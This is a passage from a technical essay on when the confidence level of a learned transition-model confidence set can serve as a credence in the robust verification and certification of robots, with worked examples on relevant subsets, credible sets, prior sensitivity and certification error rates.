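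Pr over D in the class of [ P* ∈ C(D) ] ≥ 1 − δ + ε for every P*

or the same probability is at most 1 − δ − ε for every P*. The words "for every P*" are essential. In the class of datasets with exactly 6 slips, coverage is 0 for some slip rates and 1 for others, so membership in the class does not tell the engineer whether to raise or lower q.

Pawitan and colleagues give an example in which the coverage can be worked out by hand. The unknown θ is a whole number, and each of two observations is equally likely to be θ − 1, θ or θ + 1. The interval runs from the smaller observation to the larger. It misses θ for only two of the nine equally likely pairs, when both observations are θ − 1 or both are θ + 1. Coverage is therefore 7/9, or 78%.

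| Difference between the observations | Number of pairs | Pairs whose interval contains θ | Coverage within the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |

Observations of 3 and 5 give a 78% confidence interval of [3, 5], but they also show that θ is 4, so the interval is certain to contain it. Observing 3 twice gives an interval containing only 3, which has a 1/3 chance of being right. These chances don't depend on θ, so anyone who sees the data can use them.

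Pawitan and colleagues use bets to explain why ignoring them is a mistake. A Dutch Book is a combination of bets that guarantees one side a profit. In the classical argument by Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, two people bet with each other, and a person avoids a Dutch Book by keeping the prices consistent. After observing 3 twice, a price of 7/9 for "the interval contains θ" is safe in this sense, as long as the price for "the interval does not contain θ" is 2/9. Buehler considered repeated bets, where someone who pays 7/9 every time the two observations agree will lose on average, but might win any single bet.

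To make a guaranteed profit possible from one bet, Pawitan and colleagues add a market in which other well-informed players trade the same tickets. These players notice that the observations agree and set the price at 1/3. An opponent can then buy a $1 ticket there for 33 cents, sell it to the careless bettor for 78 cents, and keep the difference whether or not the interval contains θ. Pawitan and colleagues call a confidence level epistemic if a person can use it as a price without giving an opponent a guaranteed profit in this way.

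The conclusion that 7/9 is the wrong price depends on the assumption that the market has settled on the right one. A trader whose prices differ from the market's can be exploited even when the market is wrong, so the guaranteed profit shows only that the two prices differ. There is no such market for a robot's slip rate, so the argument that applies is Buehler's weaker one, that someone who ignores a relevant subset will be wrong systematically over many cases.

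Relevant subsets also occur outside invented examples. Buehler and Feddersen (1963) and Brown (1967) found them for Student's t interval, the standard interval for the mean of normally distributed data. Wider t intervals contain the true mean more often than narrower ones.

### An empty set and a set that cannot fail

Suppose an engineer assumes that a robot has the same slip rate in two states and records 100 moves in each. The robot slips 10 times in one state and 42 times in the other. For δ = 0.05, each Hoeffding interval gets an error rate of 0.025 and a half-width of √(ln 80 / 200), or 0.148. The intervals are [0, 0.248] and [0.272, 0.568]. They don't overlap, so the confidence set for the shared rate is empty.

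The procedure still has at least 95% coverage, because empty sets count among the failures it allows. But an empty set never contains the true model, so the datasets that produce one form a relevant subset with coverage zero. The engineer's credence that this set contains the true model should be 0. A model checker using it would also find every safety property true "for every model in the set", because there is no model to violate it.

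An empty set is much stronger evidence against a shared slip rate than the 5% suggests. The set is empty only if the two counts differ by at least 30. If the slip rates were equal, that would happen in fewer than one dataset in 30,000, even at a slip rate of one half, where counts vary most. The engineer should conclude that the states almost certainly have different slip rates.

When two intervals are disjoint, Schnitzer and colleagues return to the separate intervals, which always contain at least one model. But if there really were a shared rate, at least one of the two intervals would have to exclude it, so the separate intervals would fail as well. Returning to them makes sense only because the engineer no longer believes in the shared rate.

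Pooling the counts would have hidden the problem. With 52 slips in 200 moves, the pooled interval is [0.164, 0.356], which is not empty and looks normal but contains neither of the observed frequencies, 0.10 and 0.42. Schnitzer and colleagues pool identical transitions before applying their method, so this conflict would not produce an empty set in their procedure. An auditor has to ask for the separate counts to see it.

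The opposite case arises with very little data. If the robot has slipped once in two moves, the Hoeffding half-width at δ = 0.05 is √(ln 40 / 4), or 0.96, and the interval around 0.5 becomes [0, 1] after cutting off the impossible values. It must contain the true slip rate, so q is 1. If the robot had slipped in neither move, the interval would have been [0, 0.96], which could be wrong. Here the dataset with one slip is the relevant subset, and coverage within it is 100%. But the interval is worthless because it excludes nothing. A large learned model can contain thousands of these intervals for transitions the system has never tried, and each uses a share of δ with no risk of being wrong.

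### The theorem on when no relevant subset exists

Pawitan and colleagues prove a theorem that identifies conditions under which a confidence level has no relevant subset. It concerns a single unknown number θ and a continuous statistic T, a number computed from the data, whose whole distribution shifts upwards as θ increases. The slope of the confidence distribution for T is called the confidence density. Dividing it by the likelihood of T, which is the probability (or probability density) of the observed T for each possible θ, gives an "implied prior". Multiplying this by the likelihood of the whole dataset gives

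full confidence density ∝ implied prior × likelihood of the whole dataset

If the area under this density over the interval equals γ for every possible dataset, then γ has no relevant subset, provided three technical conditions hold. The implied prior must be positive and have a finite integral over any bounded closed range of θ, its logarithm must be uniformly continuous in the data, and the ends of the interval must stay bounded when the data are bounded.

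The theorem alone doesn't guarantee that γ is also the coverage, but this follows if T is sufficient, meaning that it retains all the information in the data about θ. A single normal measurement t with a standard deviation of 1 is sufficient, and the interval t ± 1.96 meets all the conditions. Its 95% confidence level is both its coverage and, by this standard, an acceptable credence.

If T loses information, one can often recover it with an ancillary statistic, a feature of the data whose distribution doesn't depend on θ. An example is the distance between the submarine's bubbles, which carries no information about the hatch's location on its own but determines how informative the midpoint is. Calculating the confidence separately for each distance gives a 50% interval that covers the middle half of the possible locations. This is the Bayesian interval that Morey and colleagues prefer, so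 the two papers recommend the same interval for the submarine, but for different reasons.

Robinson proved in 1979 that relevant subsets disappear when there is a genuine prior, which is the easiest case to follow. Shaded cells mark success in the grid of slip rates and counts, and we can multiply each row by the prior weight of its slip rate. If the posterior probability of the interval is γ in every column, then the shaded cells in any group of columns hold a share γ of the group's total weight. If the group were a relevant subset, with coverage of at least γ + ε in every row, that share would have to be at least γ + ε, which is a contradiction. Pawitan and colleagues extend this argument to implied priors, which may have an infinite total or depend on the data.

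The theorem doesn't always give a single credence. Pawitan and colleagues give an example with two possible values of θ and two different ancillary statistics, each of which recovers all the information. For the same data and the same guess at θ, one ancillary gives a success rate of 1/2 or 3/4, depending on θ, and the other gives 1/3 or 5/6. Neither rate is consistently higher, so neither ancillary creates a relevant subset for the other. Pawitan and colleagues acknowledge that the market could not settle on an unambiguous price in this case.

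### Counts, many transitions and Hoeffding sets

Learned transition probabilities don't satisfy the theorem's conditions as stated. The first reason is that slip counts are discrete, so coverage can't match the stated level at every slip rate, and there are several ways to define the confidence distribution. For 6 slips in 200 moves, the confidence that the slip rate is below 0.05 is 94% if the calculation includes the full probability of exactly 6 slips, 91% if it includes half, and 88% if it includes none.

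The stopping rule also matters. If the engineer had let the robot move until its sixth slip, and that slip had come on move 200, the likelihood would be the same, but the version that counts half would give 94% instead of 91%. Pawitan and colleagues calculated the coverage of such intervals for samples of 10, 50 and 100. It fluctuates around 95% without a consistent bias, and the fluctuations shrink as the sample grows. An engineer with hundreds of slips can therefore treat the theorem as approximately valid, but the approximation is poor when there are only one or two slips, as is common for dangerous transitions.

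The theorem also covers only one unknown number, while a learned model may have millions. Pawitan and colleagues state that the result extends to several unknowns if the confidence region is bounded. It can fail when a statement restricts one quantity but leaves another unbounded, as the t interval does with the variance. Transition probabilities avoid this problem because they can't exceed 1. But a box of separate intervals joined by the union bound does not come from a joint confidence density, so the theorem does not apply to it.

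Hoeffding sets also fail because their width depends on the number of moves and on δ, but not on how many slips occurred, so 1−δ is not the area under any confidence density over the interval. When the stated level is 95%, the confidence can be higher and can vary with the number of slips. For 6 slips in 200 moves, the confidence that the slip rate is below 0.126 is about 99.9998%. For 100 slips in 200 moves, the confidence that the rate lies in the Hoeffding interval is about 99.4%.

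Even so, Robinson's argument can rule out a relevant subset for the robot's Hoeffding interval. If every slip rate between 0 and 1 has equal prior weight, the posterior probability that the interval contains the true rate is above 99% for each of the 201 possible counts. So in any group of counts, the shaded cells hold more than 99% of the weight, and coverage within the group can't be below 95% at every slip rate. This means no feature of the count can show that the interval is less reliable than its stated level. Nobody has to believe the equal weights, because they are used only for this proof. With four directions and 200 moves in each, equal and independent weights give the same result for all four intervals together.

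This result holds for separate intervals with a fixed number of moves. It fails for the set that assumes a shared slip rate, because that set can be empty, and an empty set has posterior probability zero under any prior.

### A test for a set in hand

Someone with a computed set and its confidence level, 1−δ, can decide whether to use that level as a credence by making four checks in this order.

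1. Look at the set itself. If it is empty, q is 0. If every interval in it is [0, 1], q is 1 and the set is of no use.
2. Look for features of the data that predict success or failure, such as disagreement between sources that the model treats as identical, or an unusual width. If the success rate given such a feature is known and is the same whatever P* is, use that rate instead of 1−δ.
3. Find out where the level comes from. If the interval uses all the information in the data and its coverage is close to 1−δ, then 1−δ is a reasonable value for q. If the procedure is conservative, 1−δ can serve only as a lower limit. To support even that, look for one proper prior (a prior whose total weight is 1) that gives the set a posterior probability of at least 1−δ for every possible dataset.
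4. Ask what else is known about the system. The case for 1−δ assumes that the data and the sampling model are all the information anyone has.

The robot's interval [0, 0.126] passes the first three checks. It is neither empty nor complete, the number of slips contains all the information about the slip rate if the model is right, and equal prior weights give a posterior probability above 99% for every count. The engineer should still check the order of the slips. Under the model, the order carries no information about the slip rate, but six slips in the last ten moves would suggest that the rate is changing. If it is, the 95% confidence level is no longer justified.

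The fourth check can overturn the result even when the interval is valid. In a comment that Replication Index quotes, the statistician Andrew Gelman imagines a study of some small effect that estimates an odds ratio of 3.0, with a 95% confidence interval of [1.1, 8.2]. He accepts this as a confidence interval, but not as a range with 95% posterior probability, because real odds ratios are much more likely to be near 1.1 than near 8.2. Similarly, an engineer may know that earlier robots of the same model slipped in about 15% of their moves. The data from the new robot's 200 moves don't include this information. If the robots are similar enough, 0.95 could be much too high a probability that the new robot's slip rate lies in [0, 0.126].

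## Calculating the probability that the true dynamics lie in the set

An engineer with knowledge from outside the dataset, such as the slip rates of earlier robots, can calculate q by expressing that knowledge as a prior, updating it with the counts, and adding up the posterior probability of every model in the set.

### From prior to credence

For a transition with two outcomes, such as a slip or a successful move, the usual prior is a Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) gives a slip rate θ a density proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1). Its mean is a/(a+b), and a larger a+b concentrates the prior more tightly around that mean. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, which treats all slip rates as equally likely. After k slips in N moves, the posterior is Beta(a+k, b+N−k).

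With the uniform prior, 6 slips in 200 moves give a Beta(7, 195) posterior for the slip rate. The credence that the robot's Hoeffding interval contains the true rate is the area under this density between 0 and 0.126. The table also gives the credence for an engineer who has records from an earlier robot that slipped in 15% of its moves, and who trusts those records as much as data from the new robot.

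| Prior | Basis for the prior | Posterior | Average slip rate | q for [0, 0.126] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | None; all rates equally likely | Beta(7, 195) | 0.035 | 99.9998% |
| Beta(15, 85) | 100 moves by the earlier robot | Beta(21, 279) | 0.070 | 99.9% |
| Beta(150, 850) | 1,000 moves by the earlier robot | Beta(156, 1044) | 0.130 | 35% |

The interval and its 95% confidence level are the same in every row. The last row is reasonable only if the two robots are nearly identical. If they may differ, the engineer should give the old records less weight, for example by counting 1,000 old moves as 100.

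An action with more than two possible next states needs a Dirichlet distribution, which has one weight for each next state. Updating again means adding the counts to the weights. The posterior probability of a set of models usually has no simple formula, so a computer estimates it by drawing thousands of random models from the posterior and calculating the fraction that fall inside the set.

A model has one such distribution for each state-action pair. If their priors are independent, their posteriors are too, and q for the whole set is the product of the separate probabilities. With 1,000 state-action pairs and a probability of 99.9% for each, q is only 37%.

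The verified failure bound β can hold even when the set misses P*. At the stairwell, for example, β still holds if the true slip rate is below the interval's lower end. An engineer who cares only about β can draw models from the posterior, calculate the failure probability of each, and find the fraction at or below β. This fraction is never lower than q, because β holds for every model in the set.

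### No failures in 20 trials

Suppose a robot completes 20 trials without a failure. The exact 95% upper bound on its failure rate θ is the rate at which 20 trials without a failure would have a probability of 5%. Solving (1−θ)^20 = 0.05 gives θ ≈ 0.139.

Suppose the engineers know that some robots leave the factory with a flaw. A flawed robot fails in 15% of runs and a sound one in 1%, so the bound of 0.139 is true if and only if this robot is sound. A sound robot completes 20 clean trials with probability 0.99^20, or 0.818, and a flawed one with probability 0.85^20, or 0.039. Bayes' rule multiplies each of these by the prior probability of that type of robot. If half of all robots are flawed, q is 0.5 × 0.818 divided by (0.5 × 0.818 + 0.5 × 0.039), or 0.955.

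| Prior probability of a flaw | Credence that the failure rate is at most 0.139 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.995 |
| 50% | 0.955 |
| 90% | 0.70 |

In the last row, 900 of every 1,000 robots are flawed. About 35 of the flawed robots and 82 of the 100 sound ones pass all 20 trials, so the bound is right for 82 of the 117 robots with clean records, or 70%. The other 883 robots fail at least once, which gives them a bound of at least 0.216, and this is correct for both types. The procedure is therefore right for 965 of the 1,000 robots, more than the 95% it guarantees, but all its errors are for robots with clean records, which a company is most likely to deploy.

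A uniform prior gives a credence of 0.957, close to the confidence level, even though it starts with an 86% probability that the failure rate is above 0.139. It spreads most of that 86% over rates such as 0.3 or 0.6, which 20 clean trials practically rule out. The trials are much weaker evidence against the flawed robot's rate of 0.15, which is just above the bound. The credence therefore depends on how plausible the rates just above the bound were to begin with, as well as on the total prior probability above it.

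### When credible and confidence intervals agree

With enough data, the choice of prior usually stops mattering. The table compares exact 95% upper confidence bounds with 95% upper credible bounds from two priors. Jeffreys's prior for a proportion is Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does.

| Failures / trials | Exact confidence bound | Credible bound, uniform prior | Credible bound, Jeffreys's prior |
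|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 20 | 0.139 | 0.133 | 0.090 |
| 6 / 200 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.055 |
| 600 / 20,000 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem is the general result behind this pattern. As data accumulate, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the usual estimate, and its standard deviation approaches the estimate's standard error. A 95% credible interval then has nearly the same endpoints as a standard 95% confidence interval. The theorem requires a correct model with a fixed number of unknowns, a true value not at the edge of the possible range, and a prior whose density is continuous and positive around the true value.

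Confidence and credible intervals converge faster under some priors, called matching priors. Welch and Peers showed in 1963 that for one unknown in a regular continuous model, Jeffreys's prior gives one-sided limits whose coverage error shrinks in proportion to 1/N instead of 1/√N. The match is rougher for transition probabilities because counts are discrete. However, the exact upper confidence bound equals the credible bound from a prior with density proportional to 1/(1−θ). Few engineers would choose this prior, because it puts infinite total weight on failure rates near 1.

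The agreement breaks down in four situations that are common in safety work.

The first case is rare events, as the row for 0 failures in 20 trials shows. The number of failures matters more than the number of trials. Even with no failures in a million trials, the bound from Jeffreys's prior would be about a third below the exact one.

The same problem is worse in states with few visits. For an action the robot has never tried, the Hoeffding interval is [0, 1], while the 95% credible bound under a uniform prior is 0.95, which comes entirely from the prior.

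A strong prior can outweigh even a large dataset, as the prior based on the earlier robot's 1,000 moves did. A prior that excludes some rates is worse. In the factory example, the prior allows only rates of 0.01 and 0.15. After 299 clean trials, the exact 95% upper bound falls just below 0.01, so both rates lie above it and q is zero. By then, sensible engineers would doubt that 0.01 was exactly right.

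A prior that looks neutral for each unknown can be extreme when there are many unknowns. Suppose an action has 1,000 possible next states, and all 200 recorded transitions went to the same one. A Dirichlet prior with weight 1 on every state adds one imaginary observation of each state, 1,000 in total. The posterior mean probability of the state that always occurred is then 201/1,200, or 17%, whereas the exact 95% lower confidence bound on its probability is 98.5%.

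### Credible sets in robust verification

Petrik and Russell's method builds a credible set for each state-action pair and then verifies against these sets as usual. They draw distributions over next states from the posterior and take their average as the centre of the set. Each draw's distance from the centre is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. They choose the smallest radius that leaves out at most a share δ/(SA) of the draws, where SA is the number of state-action pairs. By the union bound, the posterior probability that the true dynamics lie in all the sets is then at least 1−δ. They assume enough draws to make the sampling error negligible. They use 1,000 draws in their experiments, which would be too few for a large model. With 100 state-action pairs and δ = 0.05, the permitted share is half a draw.

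Their small example has three states and one action. From the first state, the true probabilities of moving to the three states are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and ten recorded transitions happen to match them exactly, with counts of 3, 2 and 5. Adding these counts to the uniform Dirichlet prior's weights of (1, 1, 1) gives a posterior with weights (4, 3, 6) and a mean of about (0.31, 0.23, 0.46).

If this one distribution receives the whole error rate of 10%, the Hoeffding formula gives a radius of 0.94, while the credible set needs a radius of about 0.5. Within a radius r, up to r/2 of the probability can move from one state to another. The probability of reaching the third state can therefore be anything from 0.03 to 0.97 in the Hoeffding set and from about 0.21 to 0.71 in the credible set.

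Petrik and Russell tested how often each method sets its lower limit on the expected value too high. In one test, an action leads to one of five states worth 1 to 5 points, and each method calculates the limit at the 95% level. Over 200 simulated datasets of each size, the limits from both the Hoeffding sets and the credible sets exceeded the true value 0% of the time, although the 95% level allows 5%. The credible sets gave tighter limits. The simulations drew the true probabilities from the same prior that the Bayesian methods used, so they do not show what happens when the prior is wrong.

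The credible set is more cautious than necessary because it protects against errors in every direction, while only errors that lower the expected value matter here. Petrik and Russell's second method, RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), uses this fact. In the five-state test, it calculates the expected value for each posterior draw and finds the limit that 95% of the draws exceed. A set containing one distribution with that expected value is then enough. The limit was too high in 5% of datasets, as intended.

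The posterior probability that this single-point set contains P* is zero, yet the bound calculated from it holds with posterior probability 95%. Someone auditing a Bayesian guarantee therefore has to check whether its probability refers to the set or to the bound.

For whole decision processes, the size of the improvement depends on the prior and the shape of the set. On RiverSwim, a standard test problem about swimming against a current, Petrik and Russel used a uniform prior and found credible sets only slightly better than Hoeffding sets. On a model of an invasive species, with an informative prior on population growth, Russel and Petrik (2018), in *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, found the limits from an earlier version of RSVF tighter than those from credible sets by almost a factor of two. None of the robust methods gave limits that were too optimistic in either problem,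 so even the tighter limits were conservative.

*Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, 2019) reports the return that each method can guarantee on RiverSwim at the 95% level, with 100 samples for each state and action. With the ordinary distance, the guaranteed return is 490 for the Hoeffding set and 2,278 for the credible set. Weighting the distance so that errors count more where they affect the return most raises these figures to 655 and 21,591. Several of the frequentist methods guarantee exactly the same return, 490.18, which suggests that their sets are too wide to guarantee more than the worst return the problem allows.

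However, the 490 comes with a coverage guarantee, while the 2,278 has a 95% posterior probability under one prior. A company that switches to the second gets a more useful number but has to justify the prior.

### A frequentist set tested against a new environment

A confidence set describes only the environment that produced its data. If a robot moves to a building with different lighting, its camera may make different errors, and the original coverage statement does not extend to them. To deal with this, *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao et al., 2025) builds and verifies an interval Markov decision process with a frequentist guarantee, then uses new data to calculate a posterior probability that the new environment falls within the old intervals.

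In Peper and colleagues' first case study, a simulated agent starts at one corner of a 12-by-12 square and has to reach a target without touching two barriers. It knows its own position but sees the target only through noisy estimates. The researchers divided the square into 576 tiles, collected 200 estimates in each tile, and computed Clopper–Pearson intervals for the probability of each estimate. They then used the model checker PRISM to calculate the worst-case probability that the agent reaches the target safely. With an error rate of 0.05, the guaranteed probability was 0.69 from the corner and 0.84 from a starting point near the target.

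They recorded 1,000 runs in the new environment and used them to update a uniform Dirichlet prior separately for each tile. They then drew random distributions from each tile's posterior and calculated the fraction that fell inside the old intervals. They used the median of these fractions over the tiles as the score for the whole system.

| Environment | Runs that succeeded | Median posterior probability |
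|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, four datasets | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Estimates shifted by 2.45 to 3.00 units, ten datasets | 50.5% down to 2.5% | 0.00 |

The score separates the two groups perfectly, but the shifts in the table are large. Peper and colleagues left out environments with smaller shifts because they could not establish whether those belonged inside or outside the model. Such borderline cases would be a harder and probably more realistic test.

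Values of 0.65 to 0.78 can be normal for an unchanged environment at a confidence level of 95%, because even a perfect match would score below 95%. Suppose there is only one unknown, and the old and new samples are equally large. The old interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the old estimate. The new estimate differs from the old one by chance, and the posterior has its own spread, so on average only about 74% of the posterior probability lies inside the old interval.

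The median is also not the probability that the whole new environment lies in the set. Verification needs all the intervals to be right, and if the posteriors are independent, the probability of that is the product of the tiles' probabilities. Suppose the new runs visited only 100 of the 576 tiles and the median was 0.78. Half of those tiles then have a probability of at most 0.78, so the joint probability is at most 0.78^50, or about four in a million. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with little data would otherwise dominate the result. The median works as a score for detecting change, but not as q.

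Their theorem about the new environment also confuses the two probabilities. It assumes that the model of the new environment lies in the interval model with posterior probability at least 1−γ, but concludes that the safety bound holds with probability at least 1−γ over validation datasets. The proof supports only a posterior probability, given the one validation dataset they collected. The theorem would be correct if its outer probability were taken over models drawn from the posterior.

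The frequentist step also needs a correction. Their algorithm, as printed, divides the error rate among the possible estimates within a tile but not among the tiles. The 95% level therefore applies to each tile separately, and the union bound gives no guarantee for all 576 together.

Their experiments do show a trade-off. A smaller error rate widens the old intervals, which makes the new environment more likely to fit inside them but lowers the safety probability that PRISM can guarantee. Peper and colleagues also halved the width of the tiles from 1.0 to 0.5, which raised the guaranteed probability from 0.036 to 0.9998 but lowered the median posterior probability from 0.46 to 0.41.

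### Credible sets can have low coverage

A frequentist may object that a 95% credible set can miss the truth in more than 5% of datasets. For example, after 20 trials without a failure, Jeffreys's prior gives a 95% upper bound of 0.090 on the robot's failure rate. If the true rate is 0.10, the robot has a 12% chance of completing 20 trials without a failure, and the bound is then too low, so its coverage at that rate is 88%.

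A Bayesian would reply that coverage averages exactly 95% if the true rates vary as the prior describes, because higher coverage elsewhere balances the low coverage at 0.10. A regulator who doesn't believe the prior still has reason to worry about the rates with low coverage, especially if they are also the dangerous ones.

To see how serious the problem is, an engineer can pick several possible values of P*, including unfavourable ones, simulate many datasets from each, and count how often the credible set misses P*. Leung and Paré (2025) carried out a check of this kind in *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions*, which designs a controller for mechanical systems whose stored energy has to be learned from data. The controller's guarantee is a posterior probability with two error budgets, one for the energy and one for the predicted motion.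 With 5% for each, the system stays safe with posterior probability at least 90%.

To test the guarantee, they repeatedly trained the controller on fresh noisy measurements of a simulated mass on a spring and counted the runs that broke a safety limit. The violation rate increased with the total budget and was closer to it when the budget was large. But the mass and the spring were the same in every run, so the test measured coverage for one true system. Testing the posterior probability would require drawing a new system from the prior for every trial.

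### The false confidence theorem

*Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017), by Balch, Martin and Ferson, raises a different objection that applies even when nobody disputes the prior. Whenever someone spreads probability smoothly over an unknown continuous quantity, some false statements about it receive a high probability in almost every dataset.

For example, suppose the robot's true slip rate is 0.03. The statement "the slip rate is not between 0.0299 and 0.0301" is then false. But with a uniform prior and 200 moves, no count of slips puts more than 0.7% of the posterior probability in that range, so the false statement has a posterior probability above 99% whatever the number of slips.

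One reply is that only someone who already knew the answer would pick that range. An engineer who assigned 99% to many such statements, without knowing the true rates, would almost always be right. This reply is good for the slip rate but weaker for satellites, where physics determines the range. Two satellites collide only if they pass within a certain distance of each other, say 20 metres. Suppose the tracking error is 100 metres in each direction and the prior is flat. Even if the best estimate is a direct hit, the posterior probability of a collision is 2%. With a tracking error of one kilometre, it falls to 0.02%. Worse tracking makes the satellites look safer, an effect that specialists call probability dilution.

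Robust verification with a confidence set does not have this weakness. It can prove a false statement only when the set does not contain P*, which happens in at most a fraction δ of datasets, whatever the statement is. For the satellites with a tracking error of one kilometre, a 95% confidence region around the estimate has a radius of about 2.4 kilometres. If the satellites are on course for a direct hit, the region includes the collision in 95% of datasets, and in those cases robust verification cannot prove that they will miss.

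For learned dynamics, a high posterior probability of safety is most misleading when the unsafe models occupy a small region compared with the spread of the posterior, as with a machine that shakes itself apart only in a narrow band of stiffness values. When the safety claim is one-sided, such as "the slip rate is at most 0.126", the unsafe values are not confined to a narrow band. An engineer who reports a high posterior probability of safety should therefore check whether it would rise if the data were less precise. If it would, the probability is high partly because the dynamics are poorly known.

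### Reporting a range over several priors

The most common objection to q is that it depends on the prior. In the factory example, the same 20 clean trials gave values of q from 0.70 to 0.995 under different priors. Bayesians can reply that q should depend on the prior, because people with different background knowledge should draw different conclusions from the same trials. That reply does not help a reader who has no prior, or who suspects the engineer chose a convenient one. The engineer can answer this suspicion by calculating q for a set of priors and reporting the lowest and highest values.

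Peter Walley's 1996 imprecise Dirichlet model is a standard way to choose such a set when there is little background knowledge. It fixes the total prior weight, s, usually at 1 or 2, and allows every way of dividing that weight among the outcomes. If an outcome has occurred k times in N trials, its average posterior probability lies between k/(N+s), where the outcome gets none of the prior weight, and (k+s)/(N+s), where it gets all of it.

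With 20 clean trials and s = 2, the posterior mean of the failure rate lies between 0 and 2/22 (0.091). The credence q that the failure rate is at most 0.139 is lowest when all the prior weight is on failure. In that case the posterior is Beta(2, 20) and q is 0.81. As the prior weight moves entirely to success, q approaches 1.

| Set of priors | Lowest q | Highest q |
|---|---|---|
| Imprecise Dirichlet model, s = 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
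| Imprecise Dirichlet model, s = 2 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Flawed or sound robot, probability of a flaw from 10% to 90% | 0.70 | 0.995 |

The first row gives 0.95 because, when s is 1 and all the weight is on failure, the prior is the one that matches the exact upper confidence bound. For such a bound, the confidence level 1−δ is therefore the lowest credence that any prior in this set gives. It can be read as a Bayesian lower limit, but only by people whose priors are as weak as the ones in the set.

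The model also handles the two cases in which a uniform prior misleads. For an action the robot has never tried, the average probability of each next state ranges from 0 to 1, which correctly reflects the lack of data. For the action with 1,000 possible next states and 200 identical transitions, the range for the observed state is 200/202 to 1 when s is 2, whereas the uniform prior gives a single figure of 17%. The number of possible states doesn't affect the range, because the total prior weight stays at s.

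But a set of weak priors can exclude pessimistic ones. The factory prior with a 90% probability of a flaw lies outside the imprecise Dirichlet model, and its q of 0.70 is below both of the model's lower limits. If the engineer has a specific reason to fear a defect whose failure rate is just above the bound, the set has to include priors that reflect it. Conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers have applied to autonomous vehicles, finds the worst prior consistent with a few beliefs that the engineer is prepared to defend.

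Sometimes the most useful figure to report is the prior at which the conclusion changes. In the factory example, q is at least 0.95 if the prior probability of a flaw is at most 53%. Readers can compare that figure with what they know about the factory. Someone whose prior probability of a flaw is 90% would need 34 clean trials, instead of 20, to reach a credence of 0.95.

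## Using the confidence level in a safety claim

An engineer who has verified a robot may want to certify it, state its failure probability or build it into a larger system. All three require a probability about that particular robot. If the engineer takes that probability from the confidence level, the safety figure can be wrong by a factor of 50 or more.

### How many certified systems are unsafe

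Suppose an authority regards a robot as safe if it fails in at most 13.9% of its runs, and certifies a robot only if the verified failure bound β, calculated with δ = 0.05, is no higher than 13.9%. If an unsafe robot is certified, β is below its true failure rate, so the confidence set must have missed P*. The probability of such a miss is at most 5%, so an unsafe robot has at most a 5% chance of being certified. Readers can easily reverse this and wrongly conclude that a certified robot has at most a 5% chance of being unsafe.

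Suppose 800 of 1,000 candidates are unsafe. The guarantee allows up to 5% of them, or 40, to get certificates on average. If half of the 200 safe robots pass, the authority issues 140 certificates, and 40 of them (29%) are wrong. With only 100 unsafe candidates, up to 5 of 455 certificates would be wrong, or about 1%. In general,

share of wrong certificates ≤ Uδ / (Uδ + Sr)

where U and S are the numbers of unsafe and safe candidates, and r is the fraction of safe candidates that pass.

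| Unsafe candidates in 1,000 | Safe candidates that pass | Wrong certificates, at most | Correct certificates | Wrong share, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 5 | 450 | 1% |
| 500 | 50% | 25 | 250 | 9% |
| 800 | 50% | 40 | 100 | 29% |
| 800 | 10% | 40 | 20 | 67% |

The pass rate matters because a small dataset gives wide intervals, so the authority rejects many safe robots while the limit for unsafe ones stays at 5%. If every candidate were unsafe, every certificate would be wrong, and the procedure would still meet its guarantee.

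The 5% is a worst case. With the exact bound and 20 trials, the authority certifies the robots that complete all 20 without a failure. A robot with a failure rate just above 13.9% passes 5% of the time, but one with a failure rate of 20% passes only 1.2% of the time. If all 800 unsafe robots failed in 20% of runs, about 9 would get certificates, and the share of wrong certificates would be 8% instead of 29%. If they failed in 30% of runs, the expected number of wrong certificates would be below one.

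The real error rate is even lower with Hoeffding intervals. Suppose the authority requires the interval's upper limit on the slip rate to be at most 0.126, so a robot passes if it slips at most 6 times in 200 moves. A robot whose true slip rate is just above 0.126 passes about twice in a million attempts, although the guarantee allows one in twenty. An auditor who knows only δ can calculate the highest possible share of wrong certificates, but not the actual share.

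### Controlling the error rate of a certification rule

The authority can use the guarantee without converting it into a probability about a particular robot. Before seeing any data, it can promise that its rule will certify at most 5% of unsafe candidates in the long run. The promise needs no prior and holds whether 100 or 800 of the candidates are unsafe. Neyman had this use in mind. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) similarly treats runs of a scenario program as Bernoulli trials, which are independent attempts with the same chance of success.

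The authority can also get a rough limit on the share of wrong certificates without knowing how many candidates are unsafe. Even if all 1,000 were unsafe, it would expect at most 50 wrong certificates. If it has issued 140, the wrong share is at most about 50/140, or 36%. This calculation requires a count of every candidate, so the authority can't do it if a company reports 140 certified robots and omits the 860 that failed.

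Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee. If a company can resubmit an unsafe robot with fresh data after each rejection, the robot's chance of being certified within 14 attempts can be as high as 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. The authority can prevent this by using an error rate of δ/2 for the first attempt, δ/4 for the next, and so on. The rates then add up to no more than δ, however often the company tries.

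### The chance that the set misses the truth

Suppose an engineer verifies a robot with β = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, and the company advertises a failure probability of 0.1%. That figure applies if the set contains P*. If the set misses P*, verification gives no limit on the failure probability, which could be as high as 1. Weighting the two cases by the credence q gives

probability that the next run fails ≤ qβ + (1−q)

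For q = 0.95, the limit is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05, or 5.1%. It is 30% for q = 0.70, the value calculated earlier for the factory where 90% of robots are flawed. So even someone who accepts 0.95 as a credence isn't justified in quoting 0.1%. Evidence that lowers β to zero without raising q would only reduce the limit from 5.1% to 5%.

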